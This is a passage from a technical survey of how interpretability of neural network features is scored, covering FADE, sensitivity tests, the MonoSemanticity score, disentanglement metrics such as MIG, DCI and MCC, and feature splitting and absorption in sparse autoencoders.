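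The way the test texts are built can also reveal the answer. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, in which activating texts had an average of 1.9 marked tokens and inactive texts had 3.6. A rule that ignores the phrase but is given the number of marks in the inactive texts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. Chen found no sign that the models had used this shortcut and did not show that any published ranking of features was wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little by itself if a rule that ignores the phrase can beat it. The descriptions do carry some information. On ordinary text without such clues, simulation with one scoring model gave an average correlation of 0.33 with the real descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

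*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the sample of examples, the model that writes the description and the description's wording. According to Chen's summary, these choices affected scores more than differences between SAEs did, and fuzzing was the least stable score. A small difference in average score is therefore weak evidence that two SAEs differ, unless the rest of the procedure was identical.

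### FADE's four scores

You can't tell from a single score whether it is low because the phrase is poor or because the feature responds to several things. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores, each from 0 to 1, to separate these problems.

**Clarity** measures whether the phrase is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts from the phrase, and FADE compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on randomly drawn natural texts:

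clarity = |2 × P(activation on a written text > activation on a random text) − 1|

If ties count as half, the probability P is the AUC, so clarity is a rescaled AUC that is 0 for a phrase that doesn't help predict the feature's activation. The published formula counts ties as zero, so it would not give 0 to a feature inactive on every text. Because clarity uses an absolute value, a neuron that is consistently less active on the concept also scores 1.

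One of the SAE features in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is only "belt". Suppose a model writes ten texts about belts, and two of them use the expression. The feature is active on those two and inactive on the other eight and on ten random texts. Pairing each belt text with each random text gives 20 wins and 80 ties, so P is 0.6 and clarity is 0.2. If the description were "under someone's belt", all ten texts would use the expression and activate the feature, and clarity would be 1.

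**Responsiveness** measures whether the feature is more active on natural texts that contain the concept than on those that don't. FADE selects texts from the feature's highest activations and from lower ranges. A language model judge rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. FADE discards the texts rated 1, then applies the clarity formula with the texts rated 2 replacing the written texts and the texts rated 0 replacing the random ones.

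**Purity** uses the same ratings but concentrates on the strongest activations. It is the AUPRC from the previous section, also called average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

where pⱼ and rⱼ are precision and recall at the jth activation threshold. The earlier example feature, whose ten strongest activations were all on inputs without the concept, would have a responsiveness of 0.98 but a purity of only 0.33.

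**Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. FADE multiplies a neuron's activation by several factors, or sets an SAE feature to several multiples of its maximum. The model then continues random texts, and the judge finds the share of continuations that express the concept. If R₀ is this share with the feature set to zero and R_max is the highest share at any setting,

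faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If the share rises from 5% to 24%, faithfulness is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2. The score doesn't measure whether the text still makes sense, and it misses features that suppress a concept.

The combination of scores helps to locate the fault. The "belt" description is close but too loose. It has low clarity, but high responsiveness and purity because the natural texts that activate the feature do contain the word "belt". Another feature is strongly active on "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. The description of a third feature captures the main concept, but low purity shows that the feature also responds to other things.

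Broad descriptions are harder to classify. Puri and colleagues show one so broad that its responsiveness and purity are both low. Boggust and colleagues, who use the same scores, say that slightly broad descriptions do well on these two and lose points only on clarity. Both can be right, because a phrase that fits much of ordinary text also fits many of the sampled texts on which the feature is inactive, while a phrase like "belt" fits hardly any of them.

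### High simulation scores with low purity

Puri and colleagues used FADE to check descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that Choi and colleagues had published in 2024. A model trained on descriptions with high simulation scores had written them. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity, meaning that some of their strongest activations were on texts that did not fit the description. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score were only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' new descriptions had slightly lower clarity than the published ones but much higher responsiveness and purity. Training the model to write descriptions with high simulation scores had apparently made them worse on other measures.

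The researchers also compared neurons and SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 randomly chosen units of each kind:

| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

SAE features had higher purity than neurons, as expected if they are less polysemantic. Their lower clarity came partly from features with descriptions like "belt", which were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce texts that activate them. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

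Descriptions based on the tokens that a feature promotes in the output had the highest faithfulness (0.29, compared with 0.21 for descriptions from activating texts) but much lower clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57). Some features may have a simple description only in terms of output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6.

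### How well cheaper judges agree with GPT-4o

FADE needs a judge to rate many texts, so most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, which is small and cheap. To check how this affected accuracy, Puri and colleagues compared the ratings of five models with those of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's ratings at each level that GPT-4o mini matched.

| Judge | Absent (0) | Partly present (1) | Clearly present (2) |
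|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

Poor agreement on partly present concepts matters less because FADE discards those texts. Errors on absent concepts can do more harm because texts without the concept are so common. GPT-4o rated the concept absent in 243,233 texts and clearly present in only 19,716. GPT-4o mini disagreed on 6.6% of the "absent" texts, or about 16,000, and agreed on 79.3% of the "clearly present" texts, also about 16,000. If it rated many of the texts in the first 16,000 as clearly present, a large part of its positive examples would be texts in which GPT-4o rated the concept absent. The published figures don't show how many it instead rated 1, for partly present, which would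 be harmless because FADE would discard them.

GPT-4o is a stand-in for people, and Puri and colleagues chose it for its benchmark results, so the table measures agreement between models. Two models can make the same error, for instance by both accepting "belt" as a fair description of "under someone's belt".

### Feature sensitivity

Low clarity can mean that the phrase is wrong, or that the feature often fails to activate when its concept is present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolate the second problem by leaving out the phrase. They collect 15 texts that activate a feature and have GPT-4.1 mini write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. It estimates recall for the concept defined by the feature's own examples. In early trials, adding an automated description to the examples made the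 new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

The researchers tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity, but some with good description scores did not. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of their descriptions, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

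One objection is that the new texts may not have captured what the examples had in common. To check, annotators who did not know where each text came from compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated to the examples.

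Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The test excluded features that were too rare or that stopped responding when their texts were shortened. This removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, so the results apply mainly to common and simple features.

Whether larger SAEs are easier to interpret depends on the score. Paulo and colleagues, who mainly used fuzzing and detection, found that SAEs with more features did better. Puri and colleagues found that a larger SAE did worse on all four of their scores, and Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger SAEs. The studies used different SAEs and descriptions, but the scores also penalise different errors. A narrow feature with a somewhat broad description can pass detection but fail tests that use newly generated texts.

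### The MonoSemanticity score for images

For vision, it is possible to ask whether a feature responds to one kind of thing without saying what that thing is. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. A separate network, the image encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two such lists gives the similarity s of the two images. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If ãₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, the MonoSemanticity score (MS) is

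MS = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. It is the average similarity of image pairs, with more weight for pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

Suppose a feature's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 for two koala photographs, 0.5 for a hockey game and 0 for a teapot. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the hockey game. The three pairs without the teapot have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and pairs with the teapot have no weight. The score is

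(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.48

If the feature were inactive on the hockey game, the score would be 0.9.

The calculation doesn't use the feature's name, so the feature would still score 0.9 if a researcher labelled it "bicycle". It would also score 0.9 if the dataset contained a hundred more koalas that did not activate it, since images with no activation have no weight. A high score is therefore evidence that the feature is coherent, but not that a particular label is right or that the feature detects every instance of a concept. A feature that responded to every red object and nothing else would match a simple concept exactly but could still score low, because the encoder may not represent a red car and a red apple similarly.

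Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions answered by 71 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and asked which set's images looked more similar to each other and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority picked the neuron with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

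The overall figure assumes that score differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Neurons picked at random usually have scores closer together than that, so agreement on a random pair would probably be lower. The score separates very coherent neurons from incoherent ones better than it ranks neurons of similar coherence.

The researchers then compared CLIP's original neurons with features from SAEs trained on the same layers. The best original neuron scored about 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In an SAE no wider than the original layer, about 90% of features scored higher than the original neurons.

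Part of this gap comes from the formula. An original neuron has some activation on nearly every image, so after rescaling, a typical image might have a weight of 0.5. If a neuron had a weight of 1 on 100 koalas and 0.5 on 49,900 other images, pairs of koalas would make up less than 0.002% of the total weight. The score would be close to the average similarity of random images, even though the 100 strongest activations were all on koalas. SAE features avoid this because they are inactive on most images. But if a feature is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of those two images, so a perfect 1.00 may come from a single pair.

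The score also depends on the encoder. If another encoder gave the koalas the same similarity of 0.9 but rated each koala's similarity to the hockey game at 0.5, the feature in the example would score 0.69 instead of 0.48. The effect on real neurons is much larger. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's original neurons average about 0.01 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. The two encoders matched the crowdworkers' judgements about equally often. Scores from different encoders can't be compared directly, and interpreting a score of 0.5 requires knowing how the same encoder rates random pairs of images.

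## How is a one-to-one correspondence between dimensions and concepts measured?

Researchers test whether dimensions and concepts match one to one by comparing every dimension with every concept. Most of the scores described so far compare one feature with one concept or phrase. A feature can get a perfect score on these even if other features represent the same concept, and a low score doesn't show which other concepts the feature represents.

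Most of the methods come from disentangled representation learning, in which researchers try to train networks to give each property of the data its own dimension. Many of the test images come from programs that draw a scene from a short list of settings. In the Shapes3D dataset, for example, the settings include the size, type and colour of an object and the colour of the wall behind it. Researchers call these properties factors of variation. They are concepts with an exact label for every image, and the program can draw them in any combination, so they can vary independently.

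The network is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, often ten, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Variants such as β-VAE and FactorVAE add penalties meant to give each number a separate role, but the penalties can't guarantee this. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) proved that whenever a model's dimensions match a set of independent concepts, another model can produce the same distribution of images from dimensions that each mix all the concepts. Unlabelled images cannot distinguish the two models, so the evaluation needs labels.

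### The mutual information gap

Most scores start from a table with one row per dimension and one column per concept. Each entry measures how strongly that dimension and that concept are related. The scores differ in how they measure the relation and how they turn the table into a single number.

Ricky Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) in 2018. Each entry in its table is the mutual information between a dimension and a concept, which is the number of bits by which knowing the dimension's value reduces uncertainty about the concept. If half of all faces have glasses, the concept "glasses" has one bit of entropy, or initial uncertainty, and a dimension that always reveals whether glasses are present has one bit of mutual information with it. To estimate mutual information from a sample, Locatello and colleagues sorted each dimension's values into 20 bins.

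For each concept, MIG takes the two dimensions that carry the most information about it:

gap = (information in the best dimension − information in the second best) / entropy of the concept

The final mutual information gap (MIG) score is the average gap over all concepts. If the two dimensions most informative about a one-bit concept carry 0.6 and 0.5 bits about it, the gap is 0.1. MIG penalises this duplication even if both dimensions encode only that concept.

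Separated attribute predictability (SAP) is the difference between the best and second-best scores when the concept is predicted from each dimension alone.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, known together as DCI. They train a model to predict each concept from all the dimensions at once. The model can be linear or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Rᵢⱼ is the importance of dimension i for predicting concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept add to 1.

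Disentanglement is calculated from the rows. For dimension i and K concepts,

pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ

The sum is the negative of the row's entropy. A dimension that matters for only one concept scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. If a dimension's shares for two concepts are 0.9 and 0.1, then D = 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53. The overall score averages D across dimensions, weighted by each dimension's total importance, so unused dimensions don't count.

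A dimension that mixes the same concepts in the same shares scores higher when the list of concepts is longer, because the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With ten concepts, a dimension with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for two of them scores 0.86, and a dimension split evenly between two concepts scores 0.70. Scores from studies with different numbers of concepts are therefore not comparable.

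Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of dimensions as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 if the predictor uses only one dimension to predict a concept. Informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error, and measures whether the dimensions contain information about the concept at all.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) showed in *DCI-ES* that if there are as many dimensions as concepts, the predictor is linear and all three of these scores are 1, then each dimension equals a different concept, though the order may differ and signs may be flipped.

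### How easy the concept is to extract

A small neural network might read a concept from one representation immediately, while another representation might need a very large network to reach the same accuracy. Informativeness would be equal for both. Eastwood and colleagues therefore added a score named explicitness. They train predictors of increasing capacity, such as deeper trees or wider networks, and plot the error against capacity. Explicitness is

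E = 1 − A / (½ × capacity range × error range)

where A is the area between this curve and the lowest error reached. The error range runs from the error of a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the average, to the best possible error.

Suppose the capacities are 0, 1 and 2, the baseline error is 1, and the three predictors have errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The area is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3 and the denominator is 1, so E is 0.7. E would be 1 if the weakest predictor had no error, and 0 if the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0.

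The extended framework, DCI-ES, also measures size, the number of concepts divided by the number of dimensions. The researchers tested it on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm holding objects, labelled with seven concepts. For comparison, they included raw pixels and an artificial representation in which every dimension was a nearly even mixture of all the correct labels.

| Representation | Predictor | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Explicitness |
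|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels | Neural network | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed labels | Random forest | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| β-VAE | Neural network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| β-VAE | Random forest | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Raw pixels | Neural network | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Raw pixels | Random forest | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The mixed labels show that a concept can be very easy to read from a representation even when no single dimension represents it. The raw pixels show that the choice of predictor may distort the disentanglement score. With random forests, they scored more than twice as high as a model designed to disentangle. A forest may rely on a few different pixels for each concept, which makes each of those pixels look specialised.

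Explicitness was also the best guide to how useful a representation was. Across 30 representations, its correlation with performance on 14 further tasks was 0.96 with linear predictors and 0.88 with random forests. With linear predictors, the correlations for disentanglement and completeness were much weaker. But the test favored explicitness, because the tasks were simple functions of the same seven concepts and the predictors used had low capacity.

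### The mean correlation coefficient

A neighbouring field, identifiability, studies whether a method is guaranteed to recover the concepts that generated the data. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, count recovery as successful if each discovered direction gives the value of one true concept, up to order and scale. The field's usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka.

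MCC fills the table with correlations and ignores their signs. It then gives each concept a different dimension, choosing the pairing with the highest total, and averages the correlations of the pairs:

MCC = (1/K) Σⱼ |corr(concept j, its paired dimension)|

Suppose dimension 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with grey hair and 0.8 with glasses, and dimension 2 has 0.7 with grey hair and 0.2 with glasses. Pairing dimension 1 with grey hair and dimension 2 with glasses gives a total of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The opposite pairing gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average correlation in the pairing with the higher total, so here it is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A version that uses rank correlation allows for dimensions that rise with a concept nonlinearly.

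Papers often report R² next to MCC. R² is the share of a concept's variance that a predictor, usually linear, can recover from all the dimensions together. It is 1 for the mixed labels above, so it does not test for a one-to-one match.

The next table compares the scores on four simple arrangements. In all four, half the faces have grey hair and half have glasses, the two traits are independent, and the dimensions together determine both.

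| Arrangement | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension for each concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical dimensions for grey hair, one for glasses | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| One dimension equal to 2 × (grey hair) + (glasses), one unused | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Two dimensions, rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

In the third arrangement, the first dimension has four possible values, one for each combination of the two concepts. Both concepts can be read completely from that dimension and not at all from any other. MIG is therefore perfect, although changing that dimension could change both the hair and the glasses. The fourth arrangement is the earlier pair of rotated neurons. Each neuron responds equally to both concepts, yet the MCC is 0.71, which sounds like a fairly good match. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) object in *Measuring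 Disentanglement* to the low scores that most measures give rotated representations, since the concepts are still separate along other directions. But the low scores are correct if the claim is about individual dimensions.

### The FactorVAE score

Researchers compute some scores with the program that draws the images rather than with a table. For the FactorVAE score (Kim and Mnih, 2018), a researcher picks a concept, such as shape, and draws a batch of images that all have the same shape but differ in everything else. If one dimension encodes shape, it should vary least within the batch, relative to its usual variation. The researcher repeats this for many batches and records which concept was constant and which dimension varied least. A simple classifier then assigns each dimension to the concept that was most often constant when that dimension varied least. The score is the classifier's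 accuracy on new batches.

A representation can score well on this test without a one-to-one correspondence. Carbonneau and colleagues built representations in which each dimension mixed two concepts, and the FactorVAE score stayed high as they gradually made the mixture more even. The β-VAE score, an older version, was still perfect when every dimension was an even mixture, because its classifier could recognise each concept from a pair of dimensions.

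### Do the scores agree?

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models, using six kinds of VAE and eight datasets. Most of the scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, and on two of its variants. The scores agreed less on the other datasets.

Two Shapes3D models illustrate how MIG and DCI disentanglement can disagree. The first model scored twice as high on MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but lower on DCI (0.77 against 0.94). When the researchers varied one dimension at a time, the pictures from the two models looked about equally disentangled. They thought the second model might be slightly cleaner, because the object's shape did not stay perfectly constant as one of the first model's dimensions varied.

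The researchers also tested how this affects model selection. They used one score to choose training settings, then checked how often a new model with those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen one. On the same dataset and the same score, it did so 81.9% of the time. This fell to 62.1% when they used a different score to evaluate the result.

The metrics disagree for two reasons. First, MIG and SAP penalise concepts that are spread over several dimensions, while DCI disentanglement penalises dimensions that mix concepts. Second, the scores depend on what the entries in the table measure. When Locatello and colleagues applied the same formula to tables of mutual information, predictor importance and single-dimension accuracy, the rankings of the models changed. They recommended the DCI formulas, ideally applied to both predictor importance and mutual information.

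Later studies found similar conflicts. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two datasets, and many pairs of scores had weak or negative rank correlations. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), one model had the highest DCI and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and another had the highest MIG and SAP scores. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders that rebuild images with a diffusion model. One version averaged 0.93 on DCI disentanglement and 0.97 on the FactorVAE score, but 0.40 on MIG.

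All of these scores were still in use in 2026. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for examining representations that combine several kinds of data, reports DCI, MIG and SAP. MCC is more common in work on identifiability. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found MCC in 25, R² in nine and DCI in two. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) also uses MCC and R².

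### Duplicates and unlabelled concepts

Carbonneau and colleagues compared the scores on representations they built by hand, so they knew the correct answer. They judged DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, partly because of how it handled duplicate dimensions. When every concept had two identical dimensions, disentanglement was 1.0 and completeness was 0.7. With four copies, completeness fell to 0.4. MIG and SAP were zero in both cases because they compare only the top two dimensions, which were identical. DCI with lasso, a linear method that drops redundant inputs, wrongly gave perfect completeness because its predictor ignored the copies.

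The researchers also argue that disentanglement usually matters more than completeness. An angle, for instance, is easier to represent with two numbers, its sine and cosine, because a single number has to jump from 360 degrees back to 0. Both numbers encode only the angle, but completeness and MIG penalise the pair. For a complex property such as a speaker's identity, requiring a single dimension makes little sense because nobody can list all the one-dimensional parts.

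They also advise reporting each property and each concept separately, and repeating the measurement several times. Random forests need careful tuning and a fair amount of data, and they took by far the most computing time of the methods compared.

Real data nearly always contain concepts that nobody has labelled. To simulate this, Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect representation of eight concepts and scored it using only some of the labels. DCI, MIG, SAP and the FactorVAE score hardly changed. A few other scores fell because they penalize dimensions that encode unlabelled concepts.

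This robustness has a drawback when the unlabelled concept shares a dimension with a labelled one. Suppose a dimension responds equally to grey hair and wrinkles, but the labels cover only grey hair and glasses. The table has no column for wrinkles, so the dimension's disentanglement is 1. Adding labels for wrinkles would lower it sharply. A high DCI score is therefore evidence of exclusivity only among the labelled concepts.

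### When concepts are correlated

Many of these scores were designed for concepts that vary independently. Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, quotes Kim and Mnih's warning that their definition of disentanglement suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets. Outside synthetic data, concepts are usually correlated. For example, tall people tend to be heavier, and grey-haired people tend to be older.

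Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, use fruit to illustrate the difficulty. If a dimension perfectly encodes the shape of a banana, we can also infer from it that the fruit is probably yellow. The dimension therefore carries information about colour, even though it responds only to shape.

Suppose half of all faces have grey hair, half are old, and the two labels agree for 90% of faces. Each label then carries 0.53 bits of information about the other. A model with one perfect dimension for each concept gets a MIG of 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. It would get 1 if the concepts were independent.

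MCC has the opposite problem, because correlation between concepts can raise the score of dimensions that mix them. Suppose one dimension equals 2 × (grey hair) + (age) and another equals (grey hair) + 2 × (age). If the concepts were independent, MCC would be 0.89. If the two labels instead agree 90% of the time, their correlation is 0.8 and MCC rises to 0.98, close to the score of 1 for perfectly separate dimensions. Joshi and colleagues proved that for mixtures of this general kind, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts approaches 1.

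Joshi and colleagues also tested DCI. Its disentanglement score stayed close to 1 for separate dimensions, apart from a dip when one concept was an exact function of another. For mixed dimensions it was often near zero, even though they still contained all the information. For correlated concepts, Joshi and colleagues recommend R² because the correlation didn't affect it in their tests. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) objects that R² measures whether a concept is predictable, which can be misleading when one concept causes another. For instance, a dimension that encodes only age predicts grey hair fairly well. R² is also equally high for separate and mixed dimensions, so it can't show whether a match is one-to-one.

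Almudévar and Ortega propose a different criterion. Once the dimension's own concept is known, the dimension should provide no further information about the others:

I(dimension; other concepts | own concept) = 0

In the example, this means checking whether the dimension still varies with age among grey-haired faces alone. A pure grey-hair dimension passes because it does not, while the dimension equal to 2 × (grey hair) + (age) still varies with age and fails.

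In practice, the method measures two broader properties. A dimension is minimal if it contains information only about its own concept, and sufficient if it contains all the image's information about that concept. The minimality measure compares the dimension with the whole image instead of a list of labels, so in principle it also detects mixing with unlabelled properties, such as the background. In the paper's experiments, the method worked for both independent and dependent concepts, while existing scores failed for dependent ones.

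A simpler remedy is to test the model on data in which the concepts are independent, even if they were correlated in the training data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) does this. This test requires enough images of rare combinations, such as young people with grey hair, which a program can generate but a collection of photographs may lack.

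An average over all concepts can hide that a model has mixed two of them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained VAEs on images in which two concepts were correlated. The standard scores showed no clear trend as the correlation became stronger, even on uncorrelated test images. When the researchers calculated the scores for only the two correlated concepts, DCI showed that the models had mixed them. The other scores showed weak trends or none.

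### More dimensions than concepts

A VAE may have ten dimensions for six or seven concepts. Large models have thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually have labels for only a few concepts. Wu and colleagues used DCI to compare the latent spaces of StyleGAN2, and Mueller and colleagues applied DCI-ES to SAE features. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* uses MCC on language-model activations. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated images and videos, has a version of MCC for cases where dimensions outnumber concepts. It keeps only the best-matching dimensions, as many as there are concepts.

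Extra dimensions can make the scores too high or too low. Joshi and colleagues tested dimensions that were all linear mixtures of five independent concepts. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as concepts to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every dimension was still a mixture. In another test, they split each concept among several dimensions that encoded only that concept. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per concept to 0.65 with ten, because it pairs each concept with only one dimension.

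Having more dimensions also makes chance matches more likely. With n inputs, the correlation between a random dimension and a concept is typically about 1/√n, and the best of m random dimensions reaches roughly √(2 ln m / n). For 4,096 dimensions and 400 inputs, the best correlation is about 0.20. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, with only twice as many inputs as dimensions, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. They advise using far more inputs than dimensions and reporting the score of a random representation of the same size.

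## Is a concept held by one feature of a language model, or spread over many?

A feature can respond to only one concept and still hold only part of it. Suppose a feature is active on every word that starts with a capital L and on nothing else. As a detector of "starts with L", it has a precision of 1, but it misses every word that starts with a lowercase l, so one or more other features must hold the rest of the concept. Completeness and the mutual information gap measure this spread when the concepts are few and fully labelled. An SAE for a language model may have 65,000 features, so the tests in this section begin by searching for the few relevant to the concept.

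Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how distinct a unit's activations are for different concepts, and found SAE features less polysemantic than the neurons of the original models. But an SAE could achieve that by splitting each concept into narrow pieces, each with its own very pure feature, so the result doesn't show whether a single feature holds a whole concept.

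### Feature splitting

Much of the evidence comes from spelling, because anyone can label a word's first letter without error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They then looked for features with directions similar to each probe's in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

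In one SAE with 16,000 features, two features matched the probe for L. One was active on tokens starting with a lowercase l, the other on tokens starting with a capital L. This is feature splitting, where a concept with one feature in a small SAE has several narrower features in a larger one. "Maths" may similarly split into algebra, geometry and so on.

Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as a problem in itself. Both L features are easy to find and name, and for some purposes a researcher may prefer having two. But testing either one alone would understate how well the SAE represents the letter.

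### Feature absorption

In another SAE, one feature looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe detected the initial S and the model could spell the word. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

This second feature supplied the first letter of "short" as well as the word itself. The cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues then set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell, relative to its average score for the other letters. The "short" feature had by far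 the largest effect, which disappeared when they first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe.

In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs where its concept is present, and a more specific feature represents the concept there. When a feature splits by upper and lower case, a person can state the rule, but absorption leaves exceptions that nobody would guess from the feature's activating examples. For a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, for instance, those examples all do start with S. Absorption may also be why some of the well-described features that Tian and colleagues tested were inactive on many new examples of their own concept.

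### Why SAE training favours absorption

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. Every input with the word "short" contains both, f₁ + f₂. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which δ, from 0 to 1, sets the degree of absorption:

feature 1 reads along f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁

feature 2 reads along f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁

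On "short", feature 1 has an activation of 1 − δ and feature 2 has an activation of 1. The output is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂, so reconstruction is perfect for any δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, and standard SAE training penalises total activation, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where feature 1 is inactive on "short". If 20% of inputs contain only f₁ and 5% contain both f₁ and f₂, full absorption reduces the average total activation from 0.30 to 0.25.

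The researchers got the same result in a small experiment, where they trained an SAE with four features on data built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific direction could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the feature for the specific one. The absorption was partial when the strength of the general direction varied. The general feature's activation was 0.22 when both directions had a strength of 1, and the feature was inactive when the general direction's strength fell to 0.75.

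SAEs that keep only the largest activations have no sparsity penalty, but they also show absorption, because using one feature instead of two lets another feature be active. Changing how many features may be active doesn't solve the problem. In Gemma Scope, first-letter features had high precision and low recall in the sparsest SAEs, and low precision and high recall in the least sparse. None matched the linear probe's F1.

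### Counting features with k-sparse probing

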